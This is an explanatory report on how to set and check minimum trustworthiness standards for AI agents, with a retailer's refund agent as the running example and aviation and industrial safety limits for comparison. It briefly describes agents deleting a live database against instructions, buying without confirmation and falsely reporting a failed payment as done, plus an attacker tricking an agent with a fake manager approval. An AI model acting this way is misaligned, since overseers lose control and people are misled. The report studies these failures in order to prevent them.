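# Minimum trustworthiness standards for AI agents: how developers and users can set them and check them

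## What it means for an AI agent to be trustworthy enough

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with some freedom to choose its actions. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write and run code, update records and pay out money. A minimum trustworthiness standard sets how well an agent must behave before an organisation lets it do a given job, and how to check that it meets that level.

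There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator. Most definitions include some independent planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set.

### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. On its own, the model can only write. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that turns this writing into action. A "harness" reads the model's output, carries out any action it requests, and returns the result to the model as new input. A "scaffold" supplies tools, such as a database query or a payment system, and often a memory. Written instructions set out the job and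 its rules. The agent then works in a loop: it plans a step, acts, observes the result, and repeats. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent. They also warn that "plan" is shorthand. The model produces output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it, but this does not show that the model understands or intends anything.

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to settle refund requests. A customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived cracked. The model first outputs a request to look up the order, and the harness runs the query and returns the record. The model then requests the refund policy, orders a $45 payment to the customer's card, and writes a polite message confirming it. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and if the record had shown a delivery eight months ago, the model would probably have produced a refusal.

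Now suppose the model misreads the policy, and the retailer owed this customer nothing. If a chatbot gives this mistaken advice to a clerk, the clerk reads it before any money is paid, and one who knows the policy may well catch the error. An agent makes the payment before anyone reads anything. Handing the task to an agent therefore removes the clerk's review, a check that nobody had to design or pay for separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as pursuing goals with much less human oversight or assistance.

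An early mistake also becomes the input for later steps. An agent that pulls up the wrong order may pay the wrong person and then email that person somebody else's details. A phone call can fix some of this, but other actions are much harder to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it.

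How much damage an error does depends only partly on the model. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it can choose its own steps without a person. With the same model, the retailer could have the agent only propose refunds for a clerk to approve, let it pay small sums alone, or let it pay everything and audit the log afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts failures between people and agents into 12 modes, based on 695 documented incidents, and reports all 12 at both low and high autonomy, though the form each mode took changed with greater autonomy. This suggests that an organisation cannot rule out a kind of failure just by limiting the agent's autonomy. It doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, because documented incidents show that a failure happens but not how often.

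### The refund agent and the people around it

The retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month, and the agent saves $4 per request compared with having clerks do the work. A wrong decision (paying a refund the retailer did not owe, or refusing one it did) loses $60 on average. Clerks get 2% of cases wrong. Wrong decisions are routine failures, meaning errors of modest cost that somebody can repair, and the retailer has set a limit of 3% for them. It accepts more errors than the clerks make in exchange for the saving. Disclosing a customer's payment data is a severe failure, because nobody can make the data secret again, and the retailer will tolerate it at most once in ten years on average.

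These two limits express the retailer's tolerance for error, meaning how often and how severely an organisation accepts that an agent will fail in a given use. The nearest official term is risk tolerance, which *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST declines to prescribe how much risk that should be, because it depends too heavily on the application and organisations with different priorities and resources may reasonably differ.

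The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, often called the enterprise user. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. There may be two developers, one selling the model and another selling the customer-service product built around it. The user is the person who gives the agent its instructions, here the customer asking for a refund. An affected third party is anyone else affected by the agent's actions, such as a second customer whose card number the agent pastes into the wrong email. That second customer never dealt with the agent and had no chance to judge it.

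These people each know different things. NIST notes that developers often don't know how a customer will use their system, while deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The developer of the refund agent knows how the model behaves across thousands of test conversations, but only the retailer knows that its order database keeps card numbers in the same table as delivery addresses.

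### Trust, trustworthiness, reliability, safety and security

An AI agent is trustworthy to the extent that there are good grounds to expect it to do its task, stay within its authority and fail only in tolerable ways. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, whereas trust is an attitude people hold, whether or not the agent deserves it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) similarly distinguishes a person's decision to rely on a system from the properties of the system that justify relying on it. People can trust an agent too much or too little. A friendly, fluent manner can raise their trust without changing the agent's error rate, and a single embarrassing mistake can destroy trust in an agent that still outperforms human clerks doing the same work.

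Reliability, the measurable part of trustworthiness, is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent performs. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts the definition in an international technical specification, which is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), European policy documents and related standards add requirements such as transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight to correct functioning.

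Writers on agents use "safety" in different ways. In the specification that NIST follows, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) uses the word to mean that the agent respects its permissions and seeks confirmation before high-risk operations such as payments. For Rabanser and colleagues, it means that harm stays bounded when the agent fails. All three definitions are about harm, and an agent can fail at its task without causing much harm.

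Security concerns whether a system keeps its data and functions intact when somebody tries to subvert it. Recent American federal guidance distinguishes this more sharply from an agent going wrong unprompted. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an AI system is the source of a "control incident", whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. (The guidance uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use it for AI, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains.) If an outsider tricks an agent into a harmful act, the trick counts as an instruction, and the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment with nobody prompting it, that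 is a control incident, and a firewall would not have prevented it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* likewise notes that technically secure systems can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions.

The refund agent shows how these properties separate:

- Suppose the clerks stop reading its log after three quiet weeks. They trust it, and three quiet weeks are poor grounds for doing so.
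- Suppose it decides 99% of requests correctly, month after month, but once in a long while attaches a customer's full payment record to its reply. It is reliable and unsafe.
- Cut it off from payment records and cap each refund at $20, and even a version that got one decision in ten wrong would be fairly safe, though nobody would call it reliable.
- A version that handles every honest customer perfectly may still pay $2,000 to a dishonest one who types that a manager has already approved the sum. That is a failure of security.

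A high score on one property does not make up for a low score on another. NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which is a good reason to be suspicious of any single trust score.

Many philosophers would object to some of this vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most of them think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about the factor. In Annette Baier's influential proposal, the factor is that trust can be betrayed. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it fails to ring, but not betrayed. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this test to AI. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But it has no goodwill towards them and nobody can hold it responsible, so on his account they can only rely on it.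 He thinks calling AI "trustworthy" is harmful because it diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

Others want to keep the word "trust". *Keep Trusting* argues that trust in AI and trust between people share a conceptual core, and that the trouble disappears once people treat them as distinct notions. A narrower dispute is about whether people can appropriately trust systems whose workings nobody can explain. Baron holds that they can, given a sound inductive basis, which is roughly a good enough record. Fan replies that the systems' opacity disqualifies them. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

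The outcome of this debate matters very little for setting a minimum standard, because "fit to rely on" could replace "trustworthy" in every important sentence. Ryan's worry about responsibility still applies, though. A retailer cannot discipline or sue its refund agent, so any duty in the standard has to rest on a person or a company. Mere reliance also has a practical advantage. Constant monitoring tends to undermine trust between people, but it doesn't offend an agent, so the retailer can check the agent as often as it can afford to.

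### The three parts of a standard

People usually trust one another with particular tasks, as they trust a plumber with the boiler. We can answer whether an agent is trustworthy if we also limit the question to a particular task. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) takes up a proposal by Jacovi and colleagues, who define a system's trustworthiness as its capability to fulfil explicit commitments fixed in advance, which they call contracts. On this view, one can ask whether the refund agent keeps its commitment to decide refund requests in line with the retailer's policy, but it makes no sense to ask whether the agent is trustworthy in general.

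To work as a minimum standard, such a commitment needs a behaviour, a limit and evidence. The behaviour is what the standard counts, defined tightly enough that two people looking at the same case would agree. "Handles refunds well" is too vague, but "the decision matches what the written policy requires" is nearly precise enough. The limit is how much failure the standard permits, and it comes from the deployer's tolerance for error. NIST's guidance gives no formula for it and leaves both the choice of metrics and the precise thresholds to human judgement.

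A standard also has to state beforehand what evidence would show that an agent meets it, which is the part drafters most easily leave out. *Update Opacity* notes that the specification NIST draws on defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". NIST calls the check validation, which means confirming through objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. For wrong refunds, the evidence might be a test on a sample of the retailer's real requests. For card numbers, it might be a fact about the design, such as the agent's database account having no permission to read them.

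Older industries have written limits of this kind for decades. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Engineers can use this target because it specifies a kind of event, a number and a measure of exposure. It would still be only an aspiration without agreed methods for showing that an aircraft meets it.

To meet a standard, a developer or deployer offers a guarantee, which is a stated assurance about the agent's behaviour together with the assumptions on which it holds. For example, a guarantee for a retailer's agent might be "The agent cannot disclose card numbers, provided that its database account lacks permission to read them and that customers do not type them into the chat." The claim would be incomplete without both assumptions. The retailer should worry about the second, because customers do type card numbers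 into the chat.

### Why "95% accurate" is not yet a standard

Developers often advertise an agent by its accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes correctly. If the refund agent scores 95%, the retailer still cannot tell from that score whether to use it.

The retailer does not know which 5% of requests the agent gets wrong. One agent might fail on every request involving a gift card, which make up 5% of the traffic, and get everything else right. The retailer could then send gift card requests to the clerks and have almost no errors left. Another agent might get one request in twenty wrong with no pattern. Rabanser and colleagues criticize average success rates for not distinguishing an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often at random. The pattern can also be unfair if the failures fall mainly on customers who write in imperfect English.

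The accuracy figure also doesn't show how bad the failures are. At the average loss of $60, the 500 wrong decisions in a month would cost the retailer $30,000. If one of the 500 also exposes a customer's payment data, the accuracy is still 95%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and is catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

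Whether a failure rate is acceptable also depends on how often the agent runs. An agent that prepares one supplier report a quarter and fails 5% of the time will fail about once in five years. At 10,000 requests a month, the same rate means 500 failures, compared with 200 for the clerks and the retailer's limit of 300. The 95% success rate may also describe single steps rather than whole tasks. The kettle refund took four steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently, and any error spoils the result, the whole refund succeeds about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Over twenty steps, the figure drops to 36%. This model is pessimistic, because real agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, but a buyer should still ask whether a quoted success rate is per task or per step.

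The last gap is between test conditions and real use. NIST wants accuracy figures always to come with realistic test sets that represent expected use. A developer's test requests may be short, polite and complete, while the retailer's customers send photographs, change their story halfway and ask about two orders at once. Even small differences in wording can matter. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but has trouble with "end my plan". A test that includes only honest customers also doesn't show how the agent will handle dishonest ones.

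A version the retailer could use would require the agent to follow the written policy in at least 97% of cases drawn at random from the retailer's last three months of traffic. Experienced clerks would judge each case without seeing the agent's answer. Payment data needs a separate clause with its own limit and kind of evidence.

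## Deciding what every agent must meet and what depends on the application

A limit of 3% wrong decisions may suit a retailer's refund agent, but it would be reckless for an agent that adjusts insulin doses and needlessly strict for one that suggests films. Other demands, such as not entering systems without permission, seem to fit all three. A standard can therefore combine a common minimum, which every agent should meet, with an application minimum, which an agent must meet for a particular use. People disagree about how much belongs in each. Some would rather compare the agent with the person it replaces, and some think no test result could justify certain agents.

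### One minimum for every agent

The argument for a common minimum is that the same failure can harm people equally in different applications. A customer whose card number leaks is equally badly off whether the agent was handling refunds or booking haircuts. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, describes a criterion of this kind that some regulators use, based on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, the criterion often leads to a limit on risk that no benefit can override.

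Some evidence also suggests that very different industries want the same things from their systems. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, and found that four dimensions of reliability kept appearing: whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, recognises when it is likely to fail, and keeps the harm small when it does. But they don't derive a shared minimum standard, and they accept that different deployments may need to weight the four dimensions differently.

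Holding every agent to the same standard would be hard to defend. A standard strict enough for an agent that doses insulin would make a film recommender too expensive to build, and patients could die if the insulin agent only had to meet a standard set for film recommenders. HSE objects similarly to requiring state-of-the-art precautions everywhere, because furniture makers would then have to keep their factories as clean as medicine factories.

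A defender of the common minimum can drop the pass mark and keep a rule about conduct. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, does this for passenger entertainment. The screens don't have to meet the regulator's requirement to function properly, because their failure only inconveniences passengers. The manufacturer must still show that they don't endanger the aircraft, for instance by catching fire, or interfere with its essential systems. Such a rule costs the maker of a trivial product very little and protects people who never chose the product. So a common minimum is plausible as long as it limits the harm an agent can do to others and doesn't specify how well the agent must do its job.

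### A separate minimum for each application

NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance, which leaves minimums to depend on the application. In its framework, it tells organisations to follow existing legal, sector or professional limits, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where there are none. NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity takes the same approach. According to the consultancy KPMG, it proposes priority levels for precautions but lets each organisation adjust them to suit its needs and tolerance. More specific guidance may follow, since NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* announces a revision of the framework and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

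Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives a stronger reason for setting standards separately for each application. She argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess its risks without first specifying the use. She borrows from automated driving the idea of an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. For the refund agent, the description might cover requests in English, about orders from the past year, for amounts up to $500. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

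Princeton researchers argue in a filing to NIST that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, according to the summary in Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The top of that range allows a hundredth as many failures as the bottom, so the filing doesn't give a single standard even for critical infrastructure.

The organisation that sets an application's minimums is often not the one that suffers when the agent fails. The retailer that tolerates one disclosure of payment data in ten years, for example, has accepted that risk for customers it never consulted. In a comment on NIST's 2022 draft, the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, asked NIST to acknowledge that organisations want profits and that tolerance of risk differs across an unequal society. It also asked for more guidance on whether to build or deploy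 a system at all.

NIST's framework gives a partial answer. It says that legal duties, policy makers, industries and communities can influence an organisation's risk tolerance, and that deployment should stop where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. This helps where outside rules exist, but the ACLU's objection still holds where they don't, and the deployer shouldn't be the only one to set the limit for harm to outsiders.

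### No worse than the person who does the job now

On one view, an agent is good enough when it does at least as well as the people who currently do the work, because replacing a worse process with a better one reduces harm even if the new process is far from perfect. NIST partly supports this view by saying that managing the risk of a system that augments or replaces human activity requires a baseline for comparison.

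The retailer's own limit would fail this test, because it allows the agent 300 wrong decisions a month and the clerks make only 200. The retailer keeps the savings, while some of the wrong decisions deny customers refunds they were owed. A strict human comparison would prevent the retailer from saving money at those customers' expense.

Equal error rates can still mean very different harms, though. The clerks' 200 errors are made by different people on different days and are spread across the customers. An agent's 200 errors might all come from misreading one sentence in the policy and affect everybody who returned a gift. The agent could also repeat the mistake thousands of times over a weekend before anyone noticed. NIST says that a human baseline is difficult to systematise because AI systems carry out different tasks from humans and perform tasks differently. For some work, such as reading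 ten million log entries a night, there is no human to compare with. Even where people have done a job for decades, their error rate may be unknown. The FAA, for example, still doesn't consider it feasible to quantify the probability of errors by flight crews.

Comparing more than averages can answer most of these objections. The retailer could consider who bears the errors, how bad they are and how quickly somebody finds them, and compare the clerks and their supervisor with the agent and all its controls. This makes the comparison much fairer, but human performance then becomes only one input to the application's minimum. Matching the human level is also not always enough. If the clerks disclosed payment data every year, an agent that did the same should not pass.

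### No full autonomy, whatever the test results

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reject one kind of agent outright, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position in its title. Mitchell and colleagues sort systems into five levels by how much control people have given up. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths, and at the third it chooses tools and their inputs. At the fourth, it decides whether to continue and with which step. At the fifth, the fully autonomous level, it writes and runs new code. The refund agent is at the fourth level, where people decide which functions exist and the system decides which to use, when and how, so the argument against full autonomy doesn't rule out the retailer's project.

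Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research and asked how greater autonomy would affect 14 values. They conclude that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy, while for other values, such as efficiency, greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues consider the last level decisive because an agent that creates its own code can open a route that no developer foresaw, and they see no clear benefit that would make up for this.

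This qualitative review gives reasons to expect harm but no rates. The historical evidence is also thin. Mitchell and colleagues describe a 1980 incident in which computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. This shows that human checks can catch a very serious machine error, but a fair tally would also have to include the human errors that machines catch.

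A test record shows what an agent did with the abilities it had during the tests, so it is poor evidence about the future behaviour of an agent that can give itself new ones. This weakens one argument for fully autonomous agents, which is that if one had worked for years and done less harm than any supervised agent, refusing to use it would cause avoidable harm. Supporters of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) argue along these lines when they say it could help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should always keep some control over such a system too, but the weakness of the test record is a better reply.

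This reply justifies refusal only if the agent can get outside its limits. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but their list of levels counts any model that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous. That includes the many coding agents that write and run code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to anything else, even though they don't meet the definition. The definition is easier to defend, and it turns the refusal into something close to a common minimum requirement that no agent may be able to remove its own limits.

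### How older industries set their limits

Regulators of aircraft, industrial plants and workplaces had to settle similar questions long before AI agents existed. The FAA's guidance sorts the failures of aircraft systems by their effects and gives each class a maximum average probability per flight hour. (10⁻³ is one in a thousand and 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion.)

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
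|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident per ten million flight hours. If about 100 failure conditions in a large aircraft could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The retailer could divide its limit in the same way. If it found five routes by which payment data could leak, an equal split would allow each route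 one disclosure in fifty years.

Besides using these probabilities, the FAA tells designers in its guidance to assume that any single component may fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that such a failure isn't catastrophic. It also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too uncertain.

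IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, applies its limits to a safety function, such as shutting off gas when the pressure rises too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). It lists the limits in two tables, one for functions that rarely have to act and one for functions that act frequently or continuously.

| Level | Seldom needed: probability of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
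|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

People often misquote these figures. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ* labels the first set "per hour", which makes SIL 4 look 10,000 times laxer than it is for a continuous function. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, without saying which kind of function they mean. That is ten times too strict for a function that seldom acts.

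To choose a level, engineers compare the risk they have with the risk they can tolerate. If the pressure in a vessel rises too high once in ten years, and a rupture is tolerable once in 5,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in every 500 times it has to act, which falls within SIL 2. There are several ways to do this analysis, and according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the choice depends on the sector and the circumstances.

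HSE suggests that an individual's risk of death from an activity becomes unacceptable at about 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million per year, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between these limits and that level, the organisation must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed.

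HSE calls these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks and says that the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, already far below the limit for workers. For most employers, the duty to keep reducing risk matters more. The retailer should likewise keep reducing risk even after the agent meets its maximum failure rate. For example, if removing the agent's permission to read card numbers takes one afternoon, the retailer should do it.

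All three bodies require worse failures to be rarer, but they set different numerical limits and measure exposure in different units, namely flight hours, demands on a safety function and years of a person's life. HSE didn't base its limits on engineering alone. The inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE quotes the inquiry's view that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

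HSE's scheme also shows that application minimums and common minimums can work together. The upper limit protects everyone, whatever the activity's benefits, and below it the balance of costs and benefits can vary by case. An agent standard can have the same structure, but nobody has yet held the public debate that would give its upper limits comparable authority.

### What can replace development rigour for a trained model

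Setting a limit is easier than showing that an agent meets it. Valves fail by wearing out, so a manufacturer can run a thousand of them and count the failures. Software failures, Khlaaf explains, are instead systematic, meaning each has a definite cause that only a change to the design or a similar change can remove. Every copy of the program has the same fault, and it may run for years without trouble only because the rare situation that triggers the fault hasn't come up.

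This is why the older standards mostly prescribe rigorous development for software instead of a measured failure rate. The FAA accepts that a complex system has too many possible states to test exhaustively. Manufacturers can instead use "development assurance", which means establishing complete requirements and verifying that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage. IEC 61508 also calls for more demanding techniques at higher SILs.

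All of this assumes that an inspector can learn how a system will behave by examining how people designed and built it. In ordinary software, the inspector can find the line of code that sends refunds above $500 to a clerk. Khlaaf objects that the design of a trained model determines how it learns but not what it learns. An inspector could approve every line of the training program and still not know whether the model will pay a customer who falsely claims to have a manager's permission. In 2023 she judged that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and comprehensive testing did not transfer to such models, and that equivalents were still missing or in development.

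The most promising replacement is to apply the old rigour to the software around the model. The retailer can follow the FAA's rule about single failures and assume that the model will sooner or later request the worst action its tools allow. The harness, the payment cap and the database permissions would then stop that action. They are ordinary software, which engineers can inspect by ordinary methods, and they stay in force whatever the model outputs.

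This approach stops working when harmful actions look the same as useful ones. A $45 refund is the same payment order whether the customer is honest or dishonest. And if an agent has to read payment records to do its job, the retailer can't take away that permission.

In those cases the retailer has to test the model's behaviour. A language model may give different answers to the same request, so it makes sense to estimate a failure rate from a sample, provided the sample resembles the requests in the agent's operational design domain. At the 3% limit, a sample of 1,000 requests would contain about 30 wrong decisions, which is enough to estimate the rate, but it would almost certainly contain no example of a failure that happens once in ten years.

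Khlaaf also suggests extending rigour to data lineage, the history of the data used to train the model. This could help developers trace the cause of a fault, but documenting the training data doesn't show what the model learned from it. The older method therefore works quite well for setting limits, but it can prove that an agent meets them mainly for the parts of the agent that aren't trained.

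### Candidates for a common minimum

A common minimum has to suit both the insulin agent and the film recommender, so it cannot set a required success rate, and it must be easy enough to meet for trivial uses. Four requirements nearly satisfy these conditions.

The first requirement is staying in scope, which means using only the actions, data and systems that the agent is authorised to use. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation. That was a failure even if the purchase was a good one. The requirement applies to every use because each deployer sets the scope for its own agent. The scope can also cover emergencies. For example, a retailer can authorise its refund agent to hand the conversation to a person if a customer threatens to harm himself. But somebody must have written the scope down, and an instruction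 such as "sort out my inbox" hardly defines one. How strong the evidence of compliance must be still depends on the harm a breach could do.

Every agent should also be stoppable. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable override systems, and no ordinary use seems to need an agent that its operators cannot stop. But stopping an agent instantly can do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving 5,000 customer records may leave both databases unusable, and one that controls a cooling system could do more harm by stopping than by continuing. NIST says that deployment with unacceptable risks should cease "in a safe manner". The common requirement should be that an authorised person can bring the agent to a safe state without relying on the model to follow a stop instruction. What counts as a safe state, and how quickly the agent must reach it, depends on the application. For the refund agent,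 for example, operators can simply cut off its access to the payment system.

Recording an agent's actions takes little extra work, because the harness already handles every action the agent requests. Without a record, the retailer couldn't find out which customers a misread policy had affected. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that recording and comparing an agent's interactions risks surveillance and loss of privacy, and a transcript of every refund conversation would contain the card numbers that customers type into the chat. So it is reasonable to require every agent to keep a record of its actions, with the time and authority for each, but not to require every agent to keep everything people say to it.

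Truthful reporting of failure is the hardest of the four to define. If the payment system times out and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, the customer stops asking and an easily repaired error goes unnoticed. The FAA similarly expects an aircraft system to inform the crew of unsafe conditions in time for them to act. Where an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the combination of the failure and a missing warning must be extremely improbable.

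Every agent, whatever its use, must meet a limited form of the requirement. It must not tell its user or deployer that it has done something when its own tool results show otherwise. The retailer can check this by comparing the agent's messages with the log. Requiring every agent to report every error would be too much, because an agent that has misread the policy may have no sign that anything is wrong. The application minimum should set how often an agent must recognise its own mistakes. The duty also doesn't extend to everyone the agent deals with, because an agent playing poker must be able to bluff its opponents.

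Whether an agent needs to be consistent depends on how it is used. A customer can reasonably expect the same refund decision on Tuesday as on Monday. But Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that taking the same steps each time may be less desirable in open-ended creative work. Someone who asks an agent for ten shop window ideas every morning doesn't want the same ten each time.

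## Listing what the agent can do and what each failure would cost

Two organisations can build agents on the same language model and still need different minimums, because the harm a mistaken output does depends on the tools the agent can use. If the model confuses two people called Chen, a calendar assistant invites the wrong one to lunch, a refund agent emails one of them the other's address, and a hospital agent might change the wrong person's prescription. Before a deployer can set an application minimum, it needs to list what its agent can do, how each action could go wrong and how much harm each failure would do.

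### How to make the inventory

Engineers in aerospace, car making and medical devices already do something similar, called failure mode and effects analysis. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI. For each way a system can fail, engineers record the causes, the signs that would reveal it and the controls that could prevent it or limit its effects. Many causes lie outside the model, such as a payment service that times out or a company with no clear rule about who handles a complaint.

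The inventory should start with everything the agent's tools, passwords and access tokens permit, even if the job needs much less. The retailer may intend its refund agent to pay up to $500, but if the payment tool accepts any sum, a $50,000 refund belongs on the list. For each action, staff can ask what would happen if the agent did it to the wrong person, in the wrong amount, twice, or without authority, or if it reported doing it when it hadn't. A clerk and an engineer should do this together, since the clerk knows how customers behave and the engineer knows what the payment system will accept.

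*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, notes that some actions are harmful only in combination. For example, an agent that can both read card numbers and send emails can disclose payment data.

Finally, staff estimate how much harm each failure would do and mark it as routine or severe. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) ranks the failures of agents already in use by multiplying severity, probability and exposure. This ranking is less helpful before launch, when nobody has a good estimate of the probability. It can also mislead, because on five-point scales a trivial error that is almost certain gets the same score as a disaster that is very unlikely (1 × 5 and 5 × 1). The retailer should record the harm separately and use it to decide how rare the failure has to be.

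### What makes a failure costly

IMDA's voluntary framework lists ten risk factors, five that affect how bad a failure would be and five that affect how likely it is. The list is explicitly incomplete, and a deployer should add at least three more: who bears the harm, how often the agent repeats the action, and how long an error goes unnoticed.

The first factor is how much error the domain can tolerate. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. If each makes a mistake once in a hundred tasks, people who attended the meeting can correct the summary, but the transaction agent has already sent money to the wrong account. IMDA also asks how many business processes depend on the agent and how critical they are. A meeting summary needs to be much more accurate if another program uses it to update the payroll.

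Scope affects how many different things can go wrong. An agent can damage a database only if it can write to it, and an agent with three fixed tools can do far less than one that operates a computer and browser as a person would. But the number of tools is a poor measure of risk. *Recursive Governance* (2026) weights each tool from 0.5 to 5, with 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading an external source and 5 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. Simply adding these weights would give an agent with 30 external data feeds the same risk score as one with six ways of wiring money, so the paper limits how much the number of tools can add to the score.

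Access to sensitive data needs separate attention because those weights would rank reading payment records among the least serious things the refund agent can do, even though the retailer's worst failure starts with reading them. The refund agent has sensitive data it could disclose, unlike an agent that answers questions about opening hours from a public website. IMDA warns that the risk grows if an agent's memory keeps such data from one session to the next.

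On reversibility, IMDA compares an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that sends emails to outsiders. Many actions fall between these two. *POLAR* (2026) grades tool calls by how fully a later action could restore the earlier state. A call gets full marks if it has an exact inverse or if somebody can still undo it within some limit. If the organisation can only compensate for the action at a loss, the score falls by the size of the loss. Calls that use something up or have effects outside the system score zero. A mistaken refund can move down this scale as time passes. The retailer may be able to cancel the payment before it settles, but afterwards it has to ask the customer for the money, and some customers won't send it back.

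*AURA-Eval* (2026) distinguishes between being technically able to restore the data and being able to undo the consequences in practice. If the refund agent emails a card number to a stranger, the retailer can delete its copy of the email, but the stranger may already have used the card.

How serious a failure is also depends on who it harms. The retailer loses money when the agent issues a refund that wasn't owed, but a customer is harmed when it discloses their card number. An inventory that records only the retailer's losses would understate the harm of the disclosure, perhaps counting only the cost of a letter of apology.

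### What makes a failure more likely, or lets it grow

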